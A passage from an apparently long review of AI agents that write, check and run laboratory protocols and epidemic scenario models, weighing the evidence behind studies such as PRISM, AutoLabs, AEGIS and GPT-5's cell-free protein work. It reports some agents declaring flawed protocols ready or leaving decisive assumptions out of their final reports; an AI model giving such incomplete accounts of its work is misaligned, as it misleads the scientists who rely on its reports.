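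Filling the wells in a different order can hide the problem. If the robot uses the same tip to fill the control, then a well for a burger that contains horse, then a well for one that doesn't, the control stays dark and the second burger tests positive.

A plate can use fresh tips throughout and still have too few wells to answer the question. Suppose two batches both contain horse, and the laboratory wants to know whether one contains 20% more. That difference shifts the signal by log₂(1.2), or 0.26 cycles. If repeat wells vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 cycles, three wells per batch give a standard error of 0.20 cycles on the difference, which is nearly as large as the difference itself. Detecting the difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 15 wells per batch. If all 15 came from a single burger, they would still provide little information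 about the rest of the batch.

Verification means checking the code and movements, while validation means checking whether results from the plate can answer the question. Assay rules fall between the two because software can check them, but only after someone has thought to write them down.

### How agents write protocols

Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system at Argonne National Laboratory that splits protocol writing among four agents. The first searches the web for a published procedure and extracts the steps and reagents. A planner then assigns each reagent a position on the robot's deck and rewrites the procedure as numbered liquid transfers. A critic checks for missing information and inconsistent volumes, and a fourth agent corrects the plan and returns it to the critic. All four use the same underlying model with different instructions, so the critic may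 well make the same mistakes as the planner.

The plan then has to become robot commands. An instruction such as "seal the plate" can require the arm to fetch the plate, carry it to a sealing machine and start the machine. PRISM uses a language model for this translation. AutoLabs, which Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) built at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), instead has language models write the steps in a restricted format, and mostly fixed code converts them into the robot's file. This makes the file's syntax reliable, but if the steps contain a wrong volume, the code will copy it into the file.

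### Testing the movements in a digital twin

PRISM runs each translated protocol in a digital twin of the laboratory before the real robots move. The twin models the instruments' shapes and joints. It reports an error if objects collide, a plate is missing or the arm cannot reach a position. The language model then uses the error message to revise the protocol.

Hsu and colleagues asked six models to translate the same qPCR plan. Five left out the commands that open the thermocycler and the plate reader, although the models had received written descriptions of each robot's constraints. Only GPT-5 produced an executable protocol on the first attempt. The others needed two or three attempts, with error messages from the twin.

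One of those successful protocols, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, passed every check in the twin but never removed the plate's seal before the fluorescence reading. The twin simulates robot movement, not liquids or chemistry, so the missing step caused no error. A human reviewer found the omission. A shared pipette tip would pass the twin's checks for the same reason.

Asking a model to review its own protocol was a poor substitute for the twin. Hsu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that put two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to look for mistakes, it identified the conflict and, after a second review, found a workable route for both plates. It then declared the protocol ready, although the plan still sent plates into closed machines and had some facing the wrong way. This was one model on one deliberately difficult task, but a physical simulation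 easily detects the kind of errors it missed.

The team also ran a PRISM protocol on the real robots. The test wells lit up, the control wells stayed at baseline, and the readings agreed with those from a scientist's manual run. This is good evidence that PRISM can produce a valid assay, though only for one standard procedure. The team checked a longer cell-staining protocol in the twin and had an expert review it, but never ran it in the laboratory.

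The comparison of models at the planning stage is less informative than it looks, because the reference answer for qPCR was a protocol that GPT-5 had written under one of the tested settings and a biologist had approved. GPT-5's perfect score in that setting was therefore guaranteed.

### Blocking commands that have not passed a check

An agent that has a checking tool may not use it. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a finite state machine, a fixed table that determines the next stage from the checks passed so far. The language model writes a draft, and a model given a second prompt reviews the science, including the experimental controls. The agent then writes robot code, which a conventional program checks against the recorded limits of 22 instruments. A single violation sends the code back for repair. GPT-5's designs for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory also had to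 pass a validation schema before they could run.

Liu and colleagues tested the system in simulation on an extended version of BioProBench, a set of biological protocol tasks. They compared it with ReAct, a common agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, and gave ReAct the same tools.

| System | Compliance with instrument limits | Accuracy of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Models prompted directly, without an agent loop | 97–100% | 21–30% |
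| ReAct | 21% | 10% |
| BioProAgent | 96% | 61% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the gap between BioProAgent and ReAct, but the top row, for models without any safeguard, matters just as much. Those models complied almost perfectly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to simple, cautious code, but most of their parameters were wrong. Even BioProAgent's parameters were often wrong. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is useful.

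The state machine was more impressive at repairing protocols with planted violations, where BioProAgent corrected 90% of them and ReAct none. Forcing ReAct to continue until its code passed only made it loop endlessly on every task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the faulty protocol data, which overloaded the model's input when ReAct tried to repair it. BioProAgent replaces such data with short labels.

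In one repair, the agent lowered a draft's centrifuge force from 25,000 times gravity to 15,000, the rotor's limit. The new setting is safe for the machine, but a sample that needs the higher force may not separate in the same time. Checking a protocol against the instrument's limits does not reveal this problem. The list of limits must also be complete, and someone has to enter them by hand for any custom equipment.

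### Amounts, timing and multiple plates

AutoLabs shows how well an agent can write laboratory procedures when it repeatedly checks its own work. Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 configurations on five chemistry experiments, ten times each, using the older models GPT-4o and o3-mini. They compared the results with expert-written procedures and scored the steps using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra steps. F1 equals 2M/(2M + missing steps + extra steps), where M is the number of matching steps.

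The best F1 scores on multi-plate syntheses exceeded 0.89, but F1 weights every step equally, so a protocol can score high and still fail. The expert procedure for the last experiment has 15 steps. A protocol that matches it but omits the step that starts the reaction still scores 0.97.

Panapitiya and colleagues therefore measured the chemical amounts separately. One request called for ethylene carbonate, supplied as a 1% solution. GPT-4o treated the solution as pure, which would put about a hundredth of the intended amount in each vial. The robot would have dispensed it without difficulty. Configurations that used the reasoning model o3-mini throughout handled the request correctly and generally made much smaller errors.

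AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. In a guided check, the model works through a list of common errors, while in an unguided check it looks for any mistake and can revise the procedure up to five times. An earlier version of the paper, *AutoLabs* (2025), reports that guided checks mainly improved the steps, while unguided checks reduced the error in amounts by more than half in most configurations. The unguided checks always used a reasoning model, so some of that gain probably came from the better model rather than the repetition.

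The hardest experiment required reactions of six different lengths, with timers and transfers between plates. Here the agents often left out settings such as stirring and heating, or added unnecessary ones, and one configuration had an F1 of 0.49 on these steps. The 2025 version traces many of the omissions to the written description of the robot, which lacked details such as suitable shaker speeds. When the agent could also consult three similar past procedures, F1 rose to 0.63.

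*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully executed only two of the five experiments. The files for the first four experiments always loaded, but those for the timed experiment had "occasional issues". PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it reports that AutoLabs translated the experiments successfully "in every instance".

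Human help did not always improve the results either. A systems engineer working with AutoLabs got much better results than the agent did alone, but still missed several errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the agent's questions got worse results than the agent did when it used its own judgement. How much a human approval step helps therefore depends on how well the person knows the robot and the chemistry.

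### Checking the rules of the assay

AEGIS (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these systems built specifically to catch the shared pipette tip. It uses 22 written assay rules, one of which requires a fresh tip between any PCR template and the no-template control. A language model checks the robot's code against the rules and lists any violations.

The code has to be read for its logic because a fault may not be visible in any single line. For example, a loop can reuse a pipette tip because of a default setting that the programmer never mentions. A conventional program that searched for suspicious patterns missed five of the faulty protocols in the test, four of them because finding the fault required following that logic.

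The test set had 24 protocols. Setty and colleagues planted one fault in each of 13, and took the other 11 from the robot manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library as correct examples. But two of the tutorial protocols reused tips improperly, which suggests that people easily overlook this mistake. Correcting the labels left 15 faulty protocols and 9 sound ones.

The best three models, including a free one, found every fault and raised one false alarm each, for an F1 of 0.97. Because 15 of the 24 protocols were faulty, a checker that flagged every protocol would score 0.77. GPT-4o without the rules scored 0.79, because it flagged eight of the nine sound protocols along with the faulty ones. With the rules, it raised only two false alarms. The rules helped mainly by stopping the models from flagging sound protocols.

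Every planted fault broke one of the 22 rules, so the score does not measure how well AEGIS finds errors that nobody anticipated. Setty and colleagues argue that it would give too many warnings on unfamiliar assays, not too few, as the models did when all the rules were removed. But a list that covers most of an assay and omits one important rule might instead make the model overconfident.

A correct protocol can still fail during pipetting, so AEGIS also monitors the pipette tip with a webcam. In recorded trials, its first-stage detector caught 23 of 36 planted failures but also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells, so at that setting it flagged normal wells almost as often as failed ones. A vision-language model reviews the suspicious cases before the robot stops. In live tests, the two stages caught all five missing tips and all three incomplete transfers of coloured dye, but none of the five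 incomplete transfers of water. The system also did worse with the smaller pipette that laboratories use for volumes of a few microlitres, which are common in qPCR.

### Troubleshooting real protocols

These systems mostly start from a standard procedure and a known goal, but much laboratory work is adapting a published procedure to different equipment or samples and working out why it failed. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills with 149 tasks based on changes that scientists had made to 96 published protocols. The scientists recorded these changes on Benchling, the laboratory software platform whose staff created the benchmark. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task.

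A model receives the protocol and a question in a scientist's words, can search the internet, and writes one answer. Another model grades the answer against a weighted list of points a good answer should cover. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. Opus 5 would reach 75.3% if a researcher always picked the best of ten answers, but a researcher able to do that reliably might not need the model's advice.

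Only 29 of the tasks are primarily about troubleshooting. In others, a model has to audit a plan or interpret a result. Sivakumar and colleagues analysed the failures informally and concluded that models are relatively good at reasoning from evidence to a conclusion, but worse at judging which explanation or approach an expert would consider most likely to be right. Troubleshooting often requires that judgement.

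*Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, by Benchling's president, Singhal, gives more concrete examples. Some answers treated a measurement as a direct result without considering calibration. Others assumed that a sample was pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't. The equivalent in the horse-meat test would be to read a faint signal as a small amount of horse without asking whether fat or salt from the burger had slowed the enzyme. The conclusion could then be wrong even if the plate had run correctly.

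No scientists took the test, so the scores don't show that models are worse than scientists. The tasks were deliberately difficult, and the models could not ask questions. The grader, GPT-5.6 Terra, was one of the nine models under test. When Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks, every model's score rose, and its own rose most, from 55% to 66%. Opus 5 came first under both graders, so its first place looks sound, but the percentages depend on the grader. Nobody carried out the suggested changes in a laboratory.

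### Tacit knowledge and written skills

Tacit knowledge is the laboratory skill that papers leave out and people acquire through practice. A published qPCR method might give the volume of enzyme but not mention that the stock is thick and needs slow pipetting, or that bubbles in a well can distort the fluorescence reading. The papers used to train a model may give the volume thousands of times but rarely include this advice.

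OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to test this knowledge. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, altered any that came from publications, and wrote three questions about realistic mistakes for each protocol. Unlike Benchling, OpenAI had 12 experts answer the questions for comparison. A test like this can only cover knowledge that the scientists could put into words.

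Developers try to supply the missing knowledge through agent "skills", which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. AutoLabs does much the same with a long prompt that includes advice such as capping volatile solvents, and AEGIS does it with its list of rules. AEGIS's results suggest that this works well when an expert can state the knowledge as a rule and the agent can check the code against it.

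Written knowledge helps less when it is incomplete or when the agent fails to apply it. PRISM's models received the robots' constraints, but most still tried to load closed machines. AutoLabs did worse where its description of the robot had gaps. Looking up past procedures did not reliably help. Rock-Torcivia reports that it improved almost every experiment in one configuration but made results worse in another, where the retrieved text sometimes added irrelevant or conflicting instructions.

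Other knowledge is local and changes with time, such as whether an instrument has drifted since its last calibration, so a fixed set of instructions will go out of date. Yang and colleagues propose stating each experiment's requirements explicitly, so that software can compare them with the equipment's current condition before and during a run. They have tried this in one battery laboratory, on a measurement of how well a liquid conducts ions.

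Some skill also depends on noticing what happens at the bench. An agent with written instructions to keep air bubbles out of the pipette still needs a way to detect them. In the recorded trials, AEGIS's camera system detected one of six bubbles.

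## Closed-loop laboratories and the interpretation of their measurements

In a closed loop, each measurement goes back to the agent, which uses it to design the next experiment. A biased measurement does more harm here than in a single experiment, because the agent may spend later rounds pursuing whatever causes the bias.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six months of using OpenAI's GPT-5 to minimize the cost per gram of protein made without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, starts with lysate, the contents of broken-open *E. coli* bacteria, which still contains the machinery that reads DNA and builds proteins. A laboratory can then add DNA for the protein it wants, along with salts, sugars, amino acids and other reagents. The test protein glows green,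 so an instrument can estimate the yield from its brightness.

GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures, each repeated in four wells, along with positive and negative controls and three columns of standards, most of them purified protein at known concentrations. A validation schema, which checks data against fixed rules, rejected designs with the wrong layout, too few replicates, unavailable reagents or forbidden volumes. Enough designs failed that the team generated twice as many as it needed.

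Software turned the accepted designs into runs of a robot protocol that Ginkgo's staff had written, so GPT-5 chose what went into the wells but not how the robots handled it. The robots dispensed the liquids, usually incubated the plates for 20 hours at 30°C, and measured how brightly they glowed. Software used the standards to convert brightness into grams of protein per litre (the titer) and returned the results to GPT-5. The model then wrote a notebook entry interpreting them and designed more plates.

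Two flawed plates passed the schema check. In one, GPT-5 had tried to change a fixed buffer volume, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, it converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, which left only glucose and ribose in every well. Smith and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1% of the designs were flawed, but that figure covers only the faults they found. A plate that makes no protein is easy to spot, and faults with less obvious effects may have gone unnoticed.

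### What changed between the rounds

The researchers changed a good deal besides the mixtures:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated several reagents |
| Step 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Returned the Step 0 results to GPT-5 |
| Step 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| Step 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New plasmid and better lysate; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller data and the leading preprint |
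| Step 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Little; the approach was similar to Step 3 |
| Step 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

In Step 0, GPT-5's notebook entries flagged high variation between replicates of the same mixture, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff traced much of this to the reagents. They diluted some so that the dispenser could deliver them accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The median variation on a plate fell to 17%.

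The plasmid, a ring of DNA that encodes the protein, and the preparation of the lysate both changed after Step 2. For Step 3, the researchers also gave GPT-5 a preprint by Olsen and colleagues that described the best recipe then known. GPT-5 had interpreted the first three rounds of experiments from little more than titers, without the readings from the positive and negative controls. It now received those readings, along with the reagent lot numbers, the dispensing errors and the actual incubation times, which could reach 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

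### How much of the gain belongs to the agent

The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for Olsen's recipe. It also yielded 27% more protein, at 3.04 grams per litre compared with 2.39.

Cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by its titer. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 per litre, and the new one cost about $1,283 ($422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre). By this rough calculation, the cheaper mixture and the higher yield contributed about equally to the lower cost per gram.

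Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the cost of Olsen's recipe. The new mixture contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. The robot workflow added the same amounts of both to every reaction, so GPT-5 did not choose them. Spending on all the other reagents fell from $60 to $26 per gram, or from about $144 to $79 per litre. That drop accounts for about a sixth of the $393 saved per litre.

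The higher yield is easier to credit to GPT-5, since its mixtures made more protein from less lysate. But the lysate had improved and the plasmid was new. Smith and colleagues compared their results with Olsen's published values. They did not run the obvious control, which was Olsen's recipe in Ginkgo's laboratory with the same lysate and plasmid. They also did not run a conventional optimizer on the same budget, so a simpler program might have done as well.

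Two pieces of evidence do favour the agent. GPT-5 suggested several of the ingredients behind Olsen's savings, including ribose and potassium phosphate, before it saw the preprint. Costs also fell again in Step 4, when the researchers changed little. I think this shows only that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. The study can't separate GPT-5's share of the 40% cost reduction from that of Ginkgo's staff.

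### The headline mixture outside its test tube

The loop ran in 384-well plates, but the headline figures come from four replicates in 2-millilitre tubes that staff filled by hand. Tubes let in more oxygen and usually yield more protein. In plates, the mixture behind those figures made only 0.29 grams of protein per litre, barely above the roughly 0.25 that Smith and colleagues estimated for Olsen's recipe from a published graph. Another of GPT-5's mixtures did almost as well in tubes, at $430 per gram, and made 0.72 grams per litre in plates. That is nearly three times the estimate for Olsen's recipe, but the standard deviation over eight replicates was 0.38 grams per litre.

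The results may not carry over to other proteins either. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve of them, six reached a yield visible on a standard gel.

GPT-5's explanations need separate tests. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine, a small molecule that binds to DNA and RNA, had a median titer of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising the protein-making machinery. But GPT-5 had chosen which mixtures received spermidine, and may have added it mainly to those that were already good. The cheapest mixture contained none. Testing pairs of mixtures that differed only in spermidine would show its effect. Smith and colleagues agree that explanations like this one need further experiments.

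### 480 plates or 580

Reports of the study's size are inconsistent. Smith and colleagues give 480 plates and 29,527 unique mixtures in their results, but over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in their discussion. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures.

The plates in the six rounds add up to 480, so 480 is the better-supported figure. The mixtures add up to 28,008, which is less than 29,527. Overlap between rounds can't explain the shortfall, because counting a mixture twice would raise the sum.

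The count of 36,000 mixtures may include repeats. At 78 mixtures per plate, 480 plates can hold 37,440 mixtures if a mixture is counted once for each plate it appears on. They also have 149,760 wells for replicates, which fits the "almost 150,000 datapoints" in the discussion. But OpenAI describes the 36,000 mixtures as unique, and neither account explains the extra 100 plates. The cost result does not depend on which count is right.

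### The A-Lab dispute

The glow that Ginkgo's instruments measured was fairly easy to interpret. Identifying a new material takes much more interpretation, as an earlier robotic laboratory showed. In November 2023, Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Its robots mixed and heated powders, and machine-learning software chose the recipes and identified the products.

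The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, producing a pattern of peaks. Software calculates the pattern a proposed structure should produce, adjusts the structure to better match the measured pattern, and estimates how much of the powder is the target.

A good match does not always identify the compound. Suppose theory predicts a crystal in which two metals occupy regularly alternating positions. In the furnace, the metals may instead share those positions at random. Both crystals can produce nearly the same strong diffraction peaks, and the ordered one may differ only by a few weak extra peaks. Software that looks only for the predicted structure can report success when the powder is a disordered material that chemists already know.

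In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's reported products and judged that about two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also found the automated fits to the X-ray data unreliable and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Ceder, who led the project, accepted in a public reply that a person could analyse the data better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

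That defence is reasonable for the robotics, which did make and measure the powders, but it does not support the claim of novelty, which depended on the analysis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) still repeats the original claim, listing the A-Lab as having synthesised new inorganic compounds.

### Binders that stuck to everything

Google researchers caught a comparable mistake inside the loop because their assay included the right controls. Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026), in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, had agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold and bind to a protein. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

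In each of three rounds, the agents designed about 1,000 DNA sequences. The laboratory mixed the DNA with magnetic beads coated in the target protein, pulled the beads out and sequenced the DNA that came with them. Sequences that were more common in this DNA than in the starting mixture appeared to bind the protein.

By that measure, the second round was a success, since the share of sequences that at least doubled in abundance rose from 6.5% to 12.4%. But the laboratory also tested the DNA on bare beads and on other proteins. After correction for the bare beads, the hit rate among new designs fell from 10.2% to 3.7%. Of the 89 sequences that bound to a protein in the wider comparison, 72 bound to another protein, either as well as myoglobin or instead of it. The share of binders specific to myoglobin dropped from 75.0% to 19.1%.

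An agent analysed the data and found that 97% of these cross-reactive sequences formed G-quadruplexes, compact folds rich in the DNA base guanine that stick to many surfaces. The agents switched most of the third round to sequences with other shapes. The hit rate rose to 33.5%, and specificity recovered to 72.4%.

Without data from the bare beads and other proteins, the agents would have had good reason to design still more G-quadruplexes. Cutts and colleagues found that a conventional machine-learning classifier, trained on early data without the bead correction, did learn to favour guanine-rich sequences, and its predictions on later rounds were worse than chance.

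The correction also needed checking. For myoglobin, the agent fitted a line relating each sequence's enrichment on bare beads to its enrichment on the target, then subtracted the bead effect. For the other main target, the clotting protein thrombin, the line sloped the wrong way, so subtraction would have created false hits. The agent detected this and proposed a different rule.

The recovery on myoglobin is persuasive but incomplete. The team tested four published myoglobin binders as positive controls, which should produce a signal if the assay works, but none did. The agents attributed this to differences in the test conditions, which is plausible, but it leaves no known binder to confirm that the assay detects real ones. The team individually synthesised eight candidates for a second test, all for thrombin. Six bound, and their binding strength agreed well with the sequencing results.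 The four strongest were modified versions of known thrombin binders.

### Errors that replicates repeat

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Google's companion study of Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026), describes VERID, a digital twin that tracks the real laboratory from one run to the next and stores video alongside a log of every command. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* presents the two studies together, but the VERID experiments used only food colouring and water, which make pipetting errors easy to see, and involved no binders.

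In the first experiment, an agent had to dilute four dyes by half, eleven times in a row. The concentration of three dyes fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 at each step, instead of 2. At a factor of 1.5, the last well would be about 24 times too concentrated. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person who watched the video found that dense dye was settling at the bottom of the wells, where the pipette picked up too much of it, and that some tips were pressed against the floor of the well. Raising the tips and mixing from bottom to top increased the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

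The agent found the cause of the second error itself. It had tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, but the twin rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the dye with seven tips instead. The eighth tip then appeared to deliver 28–47% less dye than the others.

The eighth tip appeared to deliver too little dye because it was the only one left dry. The other seven, which were used for mixing, carried extra dye on their inner walls, adding about 41% to the intended amount. Repeating the experiment would have reproduced the shortfall each time and seemed to confirm that the eighth tip was faulty. The agent instead mixed with tips two to eight and left the first dry, and the shortfall moved to the first tip. The bias came from a change that had made the protocol physically executable.

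King argues that an AI scientist should be able to tell whether a failed experiment contradicts the hypothesis or reflects a problem with the procedure, reagent, instrument or analysis. The swapped-tip test is a good small example because the two explanations predicted different results for it, whereas another replicate would have come out the same under either.

### Semiconductors grown on the first attempt

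Replicates are still needed to establish whether a procedure works reliably. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, used an extended version of Google's Co-Scientist to write recipes for growing semiconductors one layer thick by chemical vapour deposition, which heats ingredients into a gas that reacts and settles on a surface. The system fitted the recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and the researchers grew single layers of molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, each in a single attempt.

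Their abstract presents the single attempt as an achievement and gives no number of repeats. It does show that the recipes saved time on trial and error, but one success is weak evidence of how often a recipe works. Even if all three recipes had the same chance of success, three successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

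Repeat experiments matter particularly for vapour deposition. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), a systematic review that covers the growth of molybdenum disulfide by this method, cites a study of how the shape of the crucible affects the crystals. A recipe that omits such a detail may work in one furnace and fail in another.

Schmidgall and colleagues are more cautious about an MXene, a layered material made of metal and carbon or nitrogen, for which Co-Scientist designed a safer synthesis route. The reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended one, but they say further experiments must confirm its atomic structure. Claims about the A-Lab's results needed the same caution.

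### What makes a measurement support a claim

A simple model of a measurement helps to separate these problems. An instrument's reading y is related to the true amount x by

y = gx + b + ε

where g is the scale of the instrument, b is a constant bias, such as DNA sticking to bare beads, and ε is random noise that differs each time.

Averaging replicates reduces the noise in a measurement but does not change its bias or scale. If single readings have a standard deviation σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard error of σ/√n. With the 17% variation on a typical Ginkgo plate, four wells give a standard error of 8.5%. Wells on one plate also share a batch of lysate and an incubator, so an extra well provides less information than a repeat on another day with fresh materials.

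An agent that tests thousands of candidates needs to retest its best ones separately. If all 28,000 of GPT-5's mixtures had been equally good, the best would still have appeared about 35% better than average by luck, assuming normally distributed noise and a standard error of 8.5%. Smith and colleagues guarded against this by retesting leading mixtures in tubes. In the aptamer study, only eight of the 16 first-round myoglobin hits that were tested again in the second round still counted as hits, though stricter screening may explain some of the losses.

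Experimental controls estimate the bias. A negative control does this only if it is handled in the same way as the real sample and lacks only the effect under study, which is why bare beads were more informative than an empty tube would have been. A positive control guards against the opposite mistake of treating a failed assay as evidence that nothing binds.

Calibration relates an instrument's readings to known quantities. Each Ginkgo plate carried purified protein at 15 concentrations, so a dim lamp or altered detector would affect the standards and samples alike. Without such a reference, an agent can become less accurate as it collects more data. In VERID's third experiment, agents estimated the composition of dye mixtures from camera images, while a separate instrument measured the true composition. One agent's error score rose from 247 to 307 over four cycles because the dye it added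 overloaded the camera's red channel.

The successor received that agent's notes and scored 58 on the next challenge. Delley and colleagues attribute the improvement to the notes, but an earlier agent with no notes had scored 85 on a different challenge. With so few runs, the difficulty of the mixtures or chance could explain much of the difference.

Independent characterisation tests whether a result holds up under a different method or in a different laboratory, with different biases. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes an agent-guided search for proteins that bind GM2A, a protein involved in a rare group of inherited diseases. An outside company, Adaptyv Bio, tested 89 of the designs, classified nine as binders and measured the strongest in three replicates.

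A check is less independent the more it shares with the original experiment. Adaptyv used its own laboratory and instruments. The second thrombin test replaced sequencing with fluorescence, which rules out errors from copying and counting DNA, but it still used protein attached to magnetic beads, so an artefact caused by the beads could affect both tests. Only a method without beads would exclude such an artefact.

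## Scenario models and their unstated assumptions

An agent that models an epidemic under different vaccination policies has few opportunities to correct its results against observations, because no country can repeat an epidemic under another policy the way a laboratory can retest a protein binder. Its results therefore depend heavily on its initial assumptions.

### What a scenario is

A scenario is a conditional projection. It describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, for example, how many people would need hospital treatment for flu next winter if 80% of older people were vaccinated. A forecast predicts what will happen, so it has to allow for every level of vaccination that might occur. A sensitivity analysis varies an input to see how much the result changes, and the values tried need not make up a plausible future. A simulation of a known system, such as the lithium electrolyte,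 produces a prediction that a laboratory can test under the same conditions.

Scenarios are hard to score because their conditions rarely come true exactly. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for 2% and 5% growth in travel. If travel then grows by 3%, the gap between projected and actual earnings reflects both the difference between the scenario and what happened and any error in the model, but only the model's error shows whether the projection deserved trust.

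The two errors can also cancel. Suppose a model projects 40,000 flu admissions at 80% coverage, when the true figure at that coverage would have been 30,000. If coverage reaches only 60%, there might be 40,000 admissions, and the projection would match the observed total even though the model was wrong.

### Two epidemics that start alike

The standard SIR model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R). An infectious person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. The number of infectious people changes at the rate

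dI/dt = (βS/N − 1/D)I

Early on, S is close to N, so cases grow at the rate r = β − 1/D. The basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population, is βD. Combining these gives R₀ = 1 + rD.

Suppose cases grow at 0.1 per day, which doubles them every week. The early case counts determine r but say nothing about D. The share z of people eventually infected follows from z = 1 − exp(−R₀z), so it depends on D as well:

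| Infectious period D | R₀ | Share infectious at the peak | Share eventually infected | Immune share needed to prevent an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1.5 | 6% | 58% | 33% |
| 10 days | 2.0 | 15% | 80% | 50% |

Both versions fit the early data equally well, but in a country of 60 million people they differ by about 13 million infections. An agent that picks D without reporting the choice has let an unstated assumption determine the result.

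Reporting D alone would not be enough either, because many diseases have a latent period, when people have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. With a latent period of L days, the formula becomes R₀ = (1 + rL)(1 + rD). If L is 3 days and D is 5, R₀ is 1.95 and about 78% of people eventually catch the disease. Adding the latent period to the model changes the result almost as much as doubling D did.

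### Epidemic scenarios built by agents

In *Driving Epidemic Models with AI Agents*, Gozzi, Cattuto and Vespignani (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 to compare vaccination strategies for a new respiratory virus in Italy, deliberately leaving some choices to the agent. They specified an R₀ of 2.5, a latent period, an infectious period and a hospital capacity of 55,000 beds, but described the vaccination rates only in words such as "low" and "high".

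Four of the eight runs used a framework the researchers had built around their epidemic software. The agent looks up the available models and default parameters, then writes the scenario as a short configuration file. Software checks the file against permitted ranges, runs the simulation with tested code and returns a summary. In the other four runs, the agent used the software's Python interface directly.

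Without vaccination, all eight runs gave peaks of 95,000 to 99,000 occupied beds. With rapid vaccination, the peaks in the framework runs ranged from 1,090 to 45,161. The highest came from a run in which the agent took "high" to mean vaccinating 0.5% of people per day. In the other three framework runs, it chose 1.0% to 1.3%, and the peaks averaged about 1,800 beds. The framework's check could not detect this difference in interpretation because every rate was within the permitted range.

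Gozzi and colleagues identify the vaccination rate as the main source of disagreement, but it may not be the only one. Agents without the framework chose almost the same average rate as agents with it, but their lowest peak was 11,187 beds, ten times the lowest peak among agents with the framework.

In all eight runs, rapid vaccination kept hospitals below capacity and slow vaccination did not. That result depends on how early vaccination starts. In the plan that Gozzi and colleagues reproduce, it begins at full speed on the first day, when only about 200 people carry the virus. At a rate of 1% of unvaccinated people per day, about 63% of the population would be vaccinated 100 days later, when the epidemic would peak without vaccination. The agent's final report recommends investing in rollout speed and gives the vaccination rates, but does not mention the early start.

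The researchers also ran 50 sessions on five other tasks. The framework usually reduced time and cost, but they did not score the answers for accuracy.

*Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling* (Datta, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes EPIAGENT, an agent system that turns a written scenario into a diagram of how people move between states such as exposed, infectious and recovered. Language models check the diagram before the system writes a simulation and fits it to data. When the researchers removed this check, incorrect diagrams led to incorrect projections in over 87% of cases.

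The remaining cases are more worrying, because a wrong diagram could still produce a plausible curve. The fitted parameters compensated for the missing or incorrect mechanism, as in the basketball example. Such a model may match past infections and still give wrong answers about vaccines or fading immunity. Datta and colleagues confirmed that projected infections fell with more vaccination and rose when the virus evaded immunity better, but this is a weak test because almost any reasonable model would get those directions right.

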